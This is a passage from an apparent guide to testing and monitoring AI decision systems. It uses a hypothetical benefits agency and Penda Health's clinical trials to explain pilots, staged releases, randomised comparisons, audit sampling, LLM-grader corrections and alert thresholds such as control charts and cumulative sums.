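In a pilot of three applications, Greenberg and colleagues drew on 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated sessions. The travel application scored 2.88 and the TV application 4.29, but the pilot could not establish which of the three was best, because each did a different task and the method did not yet account for uncertainty in the scores.

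The pilot also did not establish why the Meal Planner application did so much worse with the script than with field testers. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that testers may have missed problems that annotators saw, that the model may handle scripted prompts badly, or that the script may not resemble real use. An agency would need to know which explanation is right, because if testers missed problems, satisfied users are in danger from problems they haven't noticed.

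The annotators also had trouble judging whether an application had broken a rule. In NIST's (2025) counts for the 508 conversations annotated in the whole pilot, annotators could not tell in 111 of the 741 answers they gave without calibration, or 15%. Nobody has shown that an application that avoids revealing plot twists will also avoid revealing information about pathogens.

NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* states that ARIA is not designed for operational, oversight, reporting or certification purposes, so a good score would not show that a system is ready for service. NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations in September 2026.

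### Limited pilots and staged releases

A limited pilot puts the system into real service in a small setting, such as one benefits office for eight weeks. Caseworkers see its answers, and the results affect claimants. The agency trains the staff, checks a random sample of claims, and interviews both staff and claimants. It can see whether caseworkers read the explanations and what they do when they are busy. But one office may have unusually keen staff or unusually simple claims, so its results may not apply to other offices. Without a comparison group, the agency also can't tell whether the system or something else changed the results. The office's claimants bear the risk, although the agency can reduce it by having a caseworker confirm every refusal.

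Penda used an earlier version of its assistant from February 2024. This version gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button, and staff used it in about 60% of visits. Penda's quality team checked 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could assess. The team also found many cases in which clinicians had ignored correct advice, and Penda rebuilt the assistant to run automatically.

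The audit found no unsafe answers in 99 cases, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, because a random sample of *n* cases with no failures is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3/*n*. In a later trial, experts judged 1.1% of 1,000 red alerts unsafe and another 3.1% somewhat unsafe. Those alerts came from a newer version and from more serious situations, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but an audit of 100 cases could easily have missed problems at such rates.

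In a staged release, the agency uses the system on a growing share of claims, perhaps 1%, then 5%, 25% and finally all of them. It expands to the next share only if the results remain good, and keeps the old process ready in case they don't. If it chooses the first claims at random, the claims still handled the old way serve as a comparison group.

Staged release is a good way to expose problems that grow with use. When Penda gave the new assistant to half its clinicians, answers slowed considerably because so many requests arrived at once. Testing before the rollout had not revealed this, and Penda's staff noticed it only by watching clinicians at work. Engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds.

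The early stages can catch only large failures. At the 1% stage, the system decides 100 claims a week, so the agency would expect four errors a week if the error rate is 4% and six if it is 6%. Random variation can easily hide that difference. Appeals come too late, because a two-week stage will end before a tribunal has overturned any refusals. The agency therefore needs people to check a sample of decisions at every stage. Claimants in the first stages face the most risk, which is a good reason not to start with the group that complains least.

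### Randomised comparisons

In a randomised comparison, the agency randomly assigns each case to the system or to the existing process. It measures the same outcome in both groups and counts each case in its assigned group, even if a caseworker ignored the system. Other differences between the groups then tend to even out, so a clear difference in outcomes is good evidence that the system caused it. People in both groups bear a risk, because either process may turn out to be worse.

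The agency could randomise claims, caseworkers or whole offices. A Swedish trial of AI in mammography randomised individual women. Randomising individual cases works poorly when staff learn from the tool, because they also apply what they have learned to cases assigned to go without it. Penda therefore randomised clinicians.

In the study by Korom and colleagues, which ran from January to April 2025, half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics got the assistant. Patients saw whichever clinician was available. After some clinicians had left, 57 with the assistant and 49 without it handled the 39,849 visits in the comparison. Doctors who didn't know about the assistant rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They found that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. For diagnosis, that was about one error fewer in every 18 visits.

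OpenAI funded this study, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors who judged the care. Those doctors relied on the written notes, and the assistant prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the assistant group said they weren't feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain.

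A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, measured what happened to patients. It randomised 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assistant group and 2.0% in the control group.

The raw odds of failure were about 8% higher with the assistant, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician they were 23% lower. The two groups were spread unevenly across clinics, which probably explains the reversal. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 of 353 patients were in the assistant group, while at Pipeline only 90 of 675 were. Randomising 103 clinicians balances clinicians only roughly, and each patient's group depended on their clinician. The raw percentages therefore partly reflect differences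 between clinics.

Even the adjusted result could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.55 to 1.08, or from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that a large benefit is unlikely and a small one possible. Experts who read 2,000 of the records rated diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate more often in the assistant group. The assistant therefore seems to improve what clinicians write down, but its effect on patient outcomes is unproven.

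Several things may have hidden a benefit. Clinicians in the two groups worked side by side and could share ideas. The trial began four days after the first study ended, so some clinicians in the control group may already have learned from the assistant. A software error also gave some control clinicians access to the assistant for a time. Penda audits its clinicians regularly, which leaves less room for improvement than in a weaker clinic. The results also may not apply to rural or public clinics.

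Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinician, Njeri, who says the assistant helped her catch a child's condition that she would have missed on any other day. Her story may well be true even if the assistant makes no difference on average. Only the comparison group can show how often children like this one get the right referral without the assistant.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the vendor promises an error rate of 4%, and the agency would reject the system at 6%. It wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if the true rate is 4%, and an 80% chance of noticing if the true rate is 6%. With *p*₀ = 0.04 and *p*₁ = 0.06, the usual formula is

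*n* = [1.96√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution's values for the 5% and the 80%. The square roots are 0.196 and 0.237, so *n* = (0.384 + 0.199)² / 0.02², or about 850 claims. Experts have to establish the right answer for each one.

If the agency instead randomises claims between the system and its caseworkers, both error rates are uncertain. The agency then needs about 1,860 claims in each group to tell a 4% error rate from a 6% one, calculated as (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.06 × 0.94) / 0.02².

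A silent trial needs fewer claims because the system and a caseworker decide the same ones. Suppose both are wrong on 2% of claims, only the system is wrong on another 2%, and only the caseworker is wrong on 4%. About 1,175 claims are then enough. Experts need to settle only the 70 or so disagreements to find out which makes fewer errors. Every answer is either pay or refuse, so exactly one of the two is wrong whenever they disagree, and agreements don't affect the difference between their error rates. To estimate either error rate, experts would also have to check a sample of the agreements.

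The numbers grow quickly if the agency asks the same question about a group that makes up 5% of claimants, such as people with irregular work:

| Test | Claims needed overall | Claims needed to include enough from a 5% group |
|---|---|---|
| System against a fixed 4% | 850 | 17,000 |
| System and caseworkers on separate claims | 3,720 | 74,400 |
| System and caseworkers on the same claims | 1,175 | 23,500 |

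The agency can avoid most of the checking by drawing extra claims from the group, but it still has to wait for enough claims to come in. The group makes about 500 claims a week, so collecting 3,720 takes more than seven weeks even if every one enters the test. Replay avoids this delay because a year's archive contains about 26,000 of the group's claims.

Randomising caseworkers instead of claims further increases the number of claims needed, because claims handled by the same person tend to turn out alike. The multiplier is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of claims per caseworker and *ρ* measures how alike one caseworker's claims turn out. With 100 claims per caseworker and a *ρ* of only 0.01, the agency needs about twice as many claims. Penda's trial averaged 94 patients per clinician. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations in which detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital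 admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients.

### What to fix before a test starts

Before it sees any results, the agency should write down what it will compare the system with, the pass mark, the stopping rule and the protections for claimants. The comparison will usually be the existing human process, measured in the same way. A system that gets 4% of cases wrong is an improvement if caseworkers get 6% wrong. Few agencies know their caseworkers' error rate, because nobody has checked those decisions as strictly as the agencies plan to check the system's.

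To set the pass mark, Singapore AISI suggests comparing the system with human performance or an earlier version, and naming failures that are unacceptable however rarely they happen. The agency testing the system might decide that refusing a terminally ill claimant is such a failure, and that after a single case it must fix the system and test again.

The pass mark should also include a limit on how much worse than caseworkers the system may be. Finding "no significant difference" isn't enough, because a small test will often miss a real difference. If the agency checked 500 claims in each group and found 4% errors in both, the system's error rate could still be about 2.4 percentage points higher. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that their own trial found no difference in serious harm but did not prove that the assistant was equally safe, because they had set no margin for safety in advance.

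Fixing the main outcome in advance also makes a disappointing result harder to overlook. The trial's main outcome was treatment failure, which did not change significantly. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* puts a secondary finding in the headline and the main result in the line below. Both statements are accurate, but a buyer who reads only the headline would miss the main result.

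A stopping rule defines when to end a test early. To limit harm, the agency could check the first 200 pilot claims and stop if it finds 15 or more errors. This rule would stop a system with a 4% error rate less than 2% of the time, and one with an 8% error rate nearly two times in three. Stopping early to declare success needs more care. If the agency checks for a statistically significant difference after each of five equal batches and stops as soon as it finds one, its chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist rises from 5% to about 14%. It should either wait for the planned number of claims or require stronger evidence at each early check.

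The two Penda studies handled consent differently. In the first, patients had signed the clinics' general form, which covered research use of their records and follow-up calls. The ethics committee required no further consent, because Penda was introducing the assistant regardless of the study. In the randomised trial, staff sought written consent before each consultation, and only 322 of 10,913 eligible patients declined.

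Consent to a test means less when the claimant needs the money to eat. The law may set conditions for testing on the public, but at a minimum the agency could tell claimants about the test and let them choose a caseworker without a longer wait. If the test fails, the agency should also reopen every claim the system decided and pay what it owes without waiting for an appeal. That requires a log of which version of the system decided each claim, which is far easier to set up before the test than to reconstruct afterwards.

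### Are these tests too slow and too risky?

Critics can object that tests in live service take months and use people who never asked to be research subjects to find out whether a product works. The Penda trial lends some support to the objection about speed. It tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and its results came out in the summer of 2026, after newer models had replaced that version. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a benchmark for one moment in time.

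But enrolling the patients took only 12 weeks. Much of the remaining time went on analysis, writing and peer review, and an agency testing its own system doesn't have to wait for a journal. It can also reuse the set-up for a replay or silent trial of a new version by doing little more than switching the model, so it could run both for every update and save the randomised comparison for changes that affect how staff work.

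An agency that releases a system without a pilot exposes everyone to an unproven system at once. Suppose the system gets 6% of claims wrong and caseworkers get 4% wrong. A four-week pilot on 5% of claims would cover 2,000 claims and cause about 40 extra errors. Four weeks of full release would cause about 800, and the agency would have no comparison group to reveal them.

This reply is weaker when the harm is rare and serious. If a system makes a disastrous mistake once in 50,000 claims, a pilot of 2,000 claims has only a 4% chance of including one. After release, a system that handles 10,000 claims a week will make one about every five weeks.

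## What can be measured once the system is running?

After release, the agency sees 10,000 new cases a week, enough to include mistakes too rare to show up in any pilot. Unlike the cases in its archive, these don't come with settled answers. The agency can count refusals the same day and successful appeals within months, but neither count gives the share of decisions that are wrong.

To find out how organisations cope with this, Rao and colleagues drew on three NIST workshops, held in April and May 2025, and a review of 87 papers. The workshops brought together federal staff, AI developers, organisations that use AI, outside evaluators and academics. Rao and colleagues sorted what people monitor into six categories, shown here with examples from the benefits agency:

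| Category | Question | What the agency could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of claims decided wrongly |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Failed requests for tax records |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent and useful to people? | Whether caseworkers understand the reasons on their screens |
| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? | Bursts of near-identical claims |
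| Compliance | Does it follow the rules? | Refusal letters that omit the right to appeal |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Rent arrears among refused families |

A good result in one category is weak evidence about another. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) review 44 studies and warn that a model's performance can decline without any obvious failure while processor and memory use look normal. They also find that many studies propose monitoring tools but few test them under realistic operating conditions. Practitioners at the NIST workshops seemed fairly sure what they wanted to measure about functionality but struggled more with how to measure it.

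### Six signals and what they miss

| Signal | When it arrives | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | At once | Broken data feeds, a new mix of claimants | Whether decisions are right |
| Outputs | At once | A jump in refusals or in uncertain scores | Whether the system or the claimants changed |
| Later outcomes | Months later | Overpayments that come to light | Cases that nobody follows up |
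| Reviewers' changes | Within days | Disagreements over referred claims | Errors in other claims, and errors that reviewers share |
| Complaints and appeals | Weeks or months later | Wrong refusals, including unexpected kinds | Wrong payments, and people who give up |
| Incidents | Irregularly | Rare, serious failures | How often ordinary errors occur |

Changes in the inputs can give an early warning. If the share of claimants with irregular work rises, the agency can use its earlier tests to predict roughly how far accuracy will fall, before anyone has checked a claim. But if a new law raises the limit on savings, some of the right answers will change while the forms may look the same as before, and statistics about inputs won't show this kind of drift.

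Output totals can also stay the same while the system gets worse. In the example week, the system refuses 1,200 claims. If it starts paying 100 of the ineligible people it used to refuse and refuses 100 more eligible people, it still refuses 1,200 claims, but its errors rise from 400 to 600.

Signals that depend on people are harder to interpret. When caseworkers change few outputs, the system may be good or the caseworkers may be inattentive. Complaints may rise because the system has got worse or because the agency has made its complaints form easier to find. One workshop attendee expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys, so most answers would come from those who were unhappy.

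People still notice failures that automatic monitors miss. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in cloud services for generative AI. That figure covers only incidents that were noticed. The paper also says that AI has no widely adopted system for recording near misses, events that almost caused harm, although mature high-risk industries record them routinely. The warehouse worker's claim was a near miss. If his caseworker had logged the duplicate pay record as a fault in the data feed, as well as paying him, the agency could have looked for other claimants whose duplicates had pushed them past 0.7.

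### Right answers that come late or never

Rao and colleagues list missing ground truth among the main barriers to monitoring, and quote a paper that describes right answers after release as often "delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". At the benefits agency, right answers are slow to arrive and take a lot of staff time to produce. If appeals take six months, October's results show how the system worked in April, perhaps two versions ago. If re-examining a claim properly takes three hours, checking 400 claims takes 1,200 hours, a month's work for about eight people.

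A lender has the third problem because its decisions determine which outcomes it sees. Suppose it receives 10,000 applications and lends to 8,000 people, 4% of whom default. It can't find out whether the 2,000 people it refused would have repaid. If 60% of them would have defaulted, it turned away 800 good customers, but if only 10% would have, it turned away 1,800. The lender's records would be the same in both cases, however long it waited.

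The lender could learn more by approving a few refused applicants at random. If it lends to 100 of the 2,000 and 30 default, it can estimate that about 30% of the whole group would have defaulted, give or take nine percentage points. This costs money and may leave some borrowers with debts they can't pay, so a lender might restrict the experiment to small loans. A hospital has even less freedom to experiment. If a sepsis alert leads to early antibiotics, the patient may never develop sepsis and the alert then looks like a false alarm, but it would be indefensible to withhold treatment at random to find out whether such alerts were correct.

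Wrongful refusals are easier to measure for benefit claims, because eligibility mostly depends on facts that were already true when the person applied. An investigator can check whether a refused claimant qualified without the agency having to pay the claim first. The US Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* describes a programme that does this for unemployment insurance. Every week, states draw random samples of both payments and denials, and trained investigators reconstruct the claims process for each case using data they have verified. When they find an overpayment, an underpayment or an improper denial, they also work out its cause, who was responsible, and what the claimant, the employer and the agency had done beforehand. The programme measures the whole claims process, but the same method can be applied directly to an AI system.

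### How an audit sample works

An audit sample is a set of decisions that the agency draws at random, or with known probabilities, and has people check to estimate the error rate. The agency could run one like this:

1. List every claim decided during the period, including those that no caseworker saw.
2. Define an error before looking at any files. Paying the right person the wrong amount might or might not count.
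3. Have a computer draw 400 claims at random. Staff shouldn't swap a difficult file for an easier one.
4. Give each claim to an experienced caseworker who can't see the system's answer. The caseworker reconstructs the case, contacting the employer or claimant where the file isn't enough.
5. Have a second caseworker repeat some of the checks without seeing the first result, to find out how often the checkers themselves disagree.
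6. Compare the checked answers with the system's original outputs, and separately with the decisions that claimants received. The first comparison gives the system's error rate and the second gives the error rate of the whole process.
7. Put right any individual mistakes.

If 16 of the 400 outputs are wrong, the estimated error rate is 4%. The usual 95% margin of error is

±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

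where *p* is the estimated rate and *n* is the number of claims checked. With *p* = 0.04 and *n* = 400, the margin is 1.9 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between about 2% and 6%. For a week of 10,000 claims, that means somewhere between about 210 and 590 errors. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks.

The margin of error depends on how many claims the agency checks and hardly at all on how many it decides. A sample of 400 is nearly as informative about a million claims as about 10,000. A large agency can therefore check a small share of its claims, but an agency that decides only 1,000 can't get the same precision by checking 40.

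Finding no errors in a sample does not show that the system makes none, as with the 99 clean cases in Penda's audit. By the same 3/*n* rule, if 300 checks find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 100 wrong decisions a week.

None of these margins allows for claims that the checkers can't settle. Suppose they sample 400 claims, find 16 errors in 380 of them, and can't trace the claimants for the other 20. The error rate in the sample could be anywhere from 4%, if all 20 decisions were right, to 9%, if all were wrong. People who have moved or lost their phones are probably not typical claimants, so the agency should report the unsettled cases instead of quietly replacing them.

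### Why referred and appealed claims mislead

Caseworkers already examine every referred claim, but their results understate the system's accuracy because it refers the claims on which its confidence is lowest. Suppose it refers 1,000 of the week's 10,000 claims and its answer is wrong on 200 of them. It is also wrong on 200 of the 9,000 it doesn't refer. The error rate on referred claims is 20%, five times the 4% rate across all claims.

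The error rate among referred claims is inflated, and it may not even rise and fall with the true rate, so an agency may not be able to use it to track changes. For example, a new payroll format might create more duplicate records, which raise the scores of some wrong answers from the uncertain range to above 0.7. Errors among about 1,000 referred claims might then fall from 200 to 150, while errors among the rest rise from 200 to 350. The error rate among referred claims would fall from 20% to 15%, although the true rate had risen from 4% to 5%.

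Appeals can make a system look worse or better than it is. If 150 refused claimants appeal and 90 win, the agency could report that 60% of the contested decisions were wrong, or that successful appeals were only 0.9% of all claims. Neither figure is an estimate of the 4%, and both omit the 100 ineligible people whom the system paid.

The agency can still check a larger share of the referred claims than of the others, as long as it knows each claim's chance of selection. It might check 200 of the 1,000 referred claims, one in five, and 180 of the 9,000 others, one in 50. It would typically find 40 errors in the first group and four in the second. Each error in the first group represents five claims and each error in the second represents 50, so the weighted total is 40 × 5 + 4 × 50 = 400 errors in 10,000 claims, which is the correct 4%. Adding the errors without weighting them would give 44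 in 380 checks, or 11.6%, which is far too high.

Weighting removes the bias, but the estimate is still uncertain. One more error among the 180 unreferred claims would add 50 errors to the estimate, while one more among the 200 referred claims would add only five. As a result, this design has a margin of about two points, no better than a plain random sample of the same size. Checking about 90 referred claims and 290 others would reduce the margin to about 1.7 points. The first split is better if the agency particularly wants to know about referred claims, and the second if it mainly wants the overall rate.

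Weighting can't help with claims that had no chance of selection. If the agency never checks payments made automatically, its audit contains no evidence about them.

### Adding a language model as grader

Checking outputs by hand is expensive, so many organisations now use a language model to mark them right or wrong. A model could grade all 10,000 claims overnight. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows why the agency shouldn't simply report the share that the model marks wrong.

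Let *e* be the true error rate, *s* the share of wrong decisions that the grader flags, and *f* the share of right decisions that it flags by mistake. The grader flags a share

*p* = *s* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*)

of all decisions. Take a grader that flags 80% of wrong decisions and 5% of right ones. With a true error rate of 4%, it flags 0.8 × 4% + 0.05 × 96% = 8%, twice the truth. If the error rate doubled to 8%, the share flagged would rise only to 11%, so the grader would also understate how much worse the system had become.

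If the agency knows *s* and *f*, it can work backwards with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

*e* = (*p* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

Here that gives (0.08 − 0.05)/(0.8 − 0.05) = 4%. But the agency can learn *s* and *f* only by having people check some of the same decisions, and when errors are rare, a small mistake in *f* changes the estimate a lot. If the grader actually flags 6% of right decisions instead of 5%, the estimate drops from 4% to 2.7%. Lee and colleagues give an interval that allows for uncertainty in these figures. In one of their examples, it takes about 200 human-checked answers to get an interval less than ten points wide, which is still too wide to tell a 4% error rate from a 6% one.

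*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) takes the average of the machine's answers over all cases, then subtracts the machine's average excess over human answers on a random sample of checked cases. Suppose the grader flags 800 of the 10,000 claims, or 8%. In the audit sample of 400, people find 16 errors, while the grader flags 32. The grader's excess is 16 in 400, or four percentage points, so the estimated error rate is 8% minus four points, or 4%.

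This works without any assumption about how good the grader is, because if a biased grader produces a large excess, the subtraction removes it. People have to check a random sample of the same claims, and nobody should have tuned the grader on those claims. Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that for averages this is the "difference estimator", an old tool from survey statistics. They extended it to many other kinds of estimate.

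A mediocre grader can make the estimate less precise than no grader at all. With 400 human checks alone, the margin was 1.9 points. Using the grader in the example and subtracting its excess widens the margin to about 2.3 points, because the grader's many false flags add noise. A later version, PPI++, reduces this problem by giving the grader a weight between 0 and 1, chosen from the data. The best weight here is a little under 0.4, which lowers the margin to about 1.6 points, the same as checking about 560 claims by hand without a grader. If the grader wrongly flagged only 1% of right decisions, the 400 checks would give the same precision as roughly 950 without a grader.

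The gain depends on the squared correlation between the grader's answers and people's. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests that a grader is worth using when this figure is 0.4 or above and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. At 0.4, the grader makes the human checks worth about 1.5 times as many. The grader in the example is at about 0.29. A language model is therefore more likely to supplement the agency's human checks than to replace them.

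An agency that is more likely to check some claims than others can still use a grader. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) ranks language models this way. It weights each human judgement by the inverse of its chance of being selected, then uses the weighted judgements to correct the grader.

### When nobody checks the grader

A grader can agree well with people and still produce too many false findings if its marks are not corrected. To justify using uncorrected marks, researchers usually have a few people mark a small sample, report a high agreement score, and then analyse the grader's marks as if people had given them. Arawjo simulated this practice in cases where there was no real difference to find. For marks on a five-point scale, false findings were most frequent at scores of 0.80–0.90 on several common agreement measures, a range researchers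 describe as "almost perfect" agreement. They fell to the expected rate only above 0.99. For right-or-wrong marks, higher agreement reduced the problem but never removed it.

This counterintuitive result has a plausible explanation. Language models that grade text tend to give higher scores to long or confident answers. If a grader is otherwise consistent, little random noise hides this bias, and a statistical test will detect it as a real difference. An agency that compares two versions of its refusal letters could conclude that the wordier one explains the law better when the grader is only giving it a higher score for its length.

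A correction can also fail if the agency measures the grader's mistakes in one setting and applies the result in another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade answers to biology questions from two smaller language models. He measured the grader's quality as *s* − *f*, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than chance. It was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3, which is hard to distinguish from chance. When a correction used the same grader error rates for both models, it ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence.

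The two models Fiedler compared are small, and his biology case is extreme. The same methods worked fairly well in mathematics. Still, the benefits agency would face a similar situation whenever it updates its system, because a grader that could spot the old version's mistakes may be poor at spotting the new version's. The agency should have people check a fresh sample after each update before comparing the two versions.

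A grader may also make the same mistakes as the system. If it reads the file with the duplicate pay record, it will probably agree that the warehouse worker earned too much, while a person who phones the employer will find the error. Prediction-powered inference corrects the estimate of the overall error rate for such cases, provided that the people in the audit do more than reread the same file. It does not identify the individual claimants outside the audit sample whose wrong decisions the grader approved.

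### A baseline for comparison

An error rate of 4% is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as last year's rate, the rate at release, or the rate for caseworkers. Rao and colleagues report a lack of established baselines, and one workshop attendee asked whether anyone had set them. Attendees also wanted "deviation thresholds", which trigger an alert when a measurement moves a set distance from the baseline. Others said it was unclear what to do after finding an anomaly.

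These findings come from notes of discussions and excerpts of papers, so they show which problems practitioners raise but not how common those problems are. Most of the material concerns generative AI, but missing baselines would be just as troublesome for a simple scoring model.

The agency can create a baseline from its silent trial or from an audit sample in the first weeks after release. In later audits, it needs to keep the same definition of an error, the same sampling method and, as far as possible, equally strict checkers. If checkers read only the files at first and later start phoning employers too, they will find more errors even if the system hasn't changed. Running the same audit on some claims that caseworkers decide without the system would help the agency distinguish a fault in the system from a change in the law or the claimants that makes claims harder for everyone to decide.

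Even with a sound baseline, a change can be hard to confirm. If the agency finds 16 errors in 400 checks one month and 24 in 400 the next, its estimated error rate has risen from 4% to 6%. If the true rate had stayed the same, a difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in five. But if the rise is real, the system is now making 200 more mistakes every week.

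## How is an alert threshold set?

If an audit of 400 claims turns up 24 errors instead of the usual 16, the agency can investigate at once or wait for more evidence. If it investigates every small rise, it will spend most of its effort on chance variation, and its staff may stop taking alerts seriously. If it waits, a real fault may produce 200 extra wrong decisions a week. The agency can calculate both risks before it sees any results and choose its threshold accordingly.

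### A control chart for the weekly audit

Take an agency that audits 400 random claims every week and has a normal error rate of 4%. It expects 16 errors per audit, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.04 × 0.96), or 3.9. A control chart, the tool that Shewhart developed for factories, plots each week's result against limits set three standard deviations from the normal level. For a proportion, University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives the upper limit as

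*p* + 3√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the normal rate and *n* is the number of claims checked. Here the limit is 4% plus three times 0.98 percentage points, or 6.9%. That is 27.8 errors, so the agency investigates when it finds 28 or more.

The binomial distribution gives the chance of each possible number of errors in a random sample. If the true rate stays at 4%, the chance of 28 or more errors is 0.34%, or a false alarm about one week in 300. If the true rate rises to 6%, the chance is 22.6% each week, so the average wait for an alarm is 1/0.226, or 4.4 weeks, by which time the system has made nearly 900 extra mistakes.

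A lower limit shortens the wait but raises more false alarms:

| Investigate at | False alarms if the rate stays at 4% | Average wait if it rises to 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 21 errors (just over 5%) | One week in 8 | 1.3 weeks |
| 24 errors (6%) | One week in 30 | 1.9 weeks |
| 28 errors (7%) | One week in 300 | 4.4 weeks |

An alert threshold of 5% would send staff looking for a non-existent fault six or seven times a year. Whether that is too often depends on what an investigation costs and how much harm 200 wrong decisions do.

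A larger audit detects a rise in errors sooner and causes fewer false alarms, but at three hours per claim, checking 400 a week would take more than 30 people. If the agency checks only 100 a week, the three-standard-deviation limit is 10 errors. Detecting a rise in the error rate to 6% then takes 13 weeks on average, and false alarms are about twice as frequent as with 400.

The chart also has a lower limit, at 4 errors. A count that low would be very unusual if the true error rate were 4%. The system may have improved, but the checkers may also have started missing mistakes, so a low count is worth investigating too.

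These figures depend on two assumptions. The first is that the normal rate is 4%. A single audit of 400 can't establish that, because its margin of error is about two percentage points. If the true rate has been 5% all along, the chart will raise an alarm about one week in 21 even though nothing has changed. Combining ten weeks of audits reduces the margin to 0.6 points.

The other assumption is that errors occur independently. One payroll company's faulty file might cause a dozen errors in the same week and none in the next, so weekly counts would vary more than the binomial distribution predicts. The agency can check this by calculating the standard deviation of its past weekly counts. If it is 5 errors instead of 3.9, the limit should be about 31.

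### Adding up small rises

A control chart checks each week separately, so it doesn't flag a run of slightly high results. Some users add rules to detect such patterns, but NCSS's *P Charts* warns that these "runs tests" produce more false alarms, especially when people use several at once.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, carries the evidence forward from week to week:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *μ*₀ − *k*)

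Here *x*ₜ is the number of errors in week *t*, *μ*₀ is the normal number, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. *S*ₜ is the running total, which starts at zero and can't fall below it. The agency investigates when *S*ₜ exceeds a chosen limit, *h*.

SigmaXL, which sells software for these charts, explains that *k* should be half the size of the rise that the user wants to catch quickly. A rise from 4% to 6% is 8 extra errors in 400, so *k* is 4. Each week the agency adds the number of errors above 20, or subtracts the number below 20. With *h* set at 9, six audits might go like this:

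| Week | Errors found | *S*ₜ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | 0 |
| 3 | 23 | 3 |
| 4 | 25 | 8 |
| 5 | 19 | 7 |
| 6 | 26 | 13 (alarm) |

No week reaches 28 errors, so the control chart raises no alarm. The cumulative sum raises one in week 6 because three of the last four results were well above normal. The sum has a floor at zero because a long run of good weeks would otherwise push it so low that it could hide a later fault.

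SAS, another software company, describes choosing *h* and *k* by the average run length, the expected number of samples before an alarm. It should be long when the process is on target and short after a shift. For the 400-claim audit, the average run lengths in weeks are:

| True error rate | Control chart, 28 errors | Cumulative sum, *k* = 4, *h* = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (no change) | About 300 | About 380 |
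| 5% | 21 | 11 |
| 6% | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 8% | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The cumulative sum detects a small, lasting rise in about half the time the other method takes, and it raises fewer false alarms. It is no faster at detecting a sudden jump to 8%, which either method usually catches in the first audit. An agency can run both on the same audits, but it will get more false alarms than from either alone.

After a repair, the agency may want to know quickly whether the fault is still there. The documentation for JMP, a statistics package, describes starting the sum at a "head start" value above zero for this purpose. If *S* starts at 4 instead of 0, fewer bad weeks are enough to set off the alarm when the repair has missed a fault.

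### Why a significance test every week goes wrong

An agency might instead run an ordinary significance test on each weekly audit and investigate every result that is significant at the 5% level. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Pooling all the data so far and testing the total each week also raises the chance of a false alarm above 5%, as repeated early checks do in a pilot.

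Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated 1,000 sequences of up to 1,000 observations and recalculated an ordinary confidence bound as the data came in. The bound was supposed to be wrong 10% of the time. It met that standard when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed beforehand, but when they checked it continuously, the share of sequences with a false alarm quickly passed 10%. Dividing the 10% among the planned checks controlled the false alarms but widened the bounds so much that real changes were harder to detect.

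A sequential test is designed to allow repeated checks. It can be understood as a bet that the error rate is above 4%. The agency starts with an imaginary stake of £1. It multiplies the stake by 0.06/0.04, or 1.5, for every audited claim that proves wrong, and by 0.94/0.96, or about 0.98, for every correct one. If the true rate is 4%, the gains and losses balance on average, so the chance that the stake ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the agency checks. An agency that raises an alarm at £20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the system's life.

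If the true rate is 6% from the beginning, the stake typically grows 20-fold in about 660 claims, which is less than two weeks of audits. A later rise takes longer to detect. Ten good weeks typically shrink the stake to about a ten-millionth of a pound, and the stake then needs another ten weeks at 6% to reach £20. The cumulative sum avoids this delay because it never falls below zero, but it will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough.

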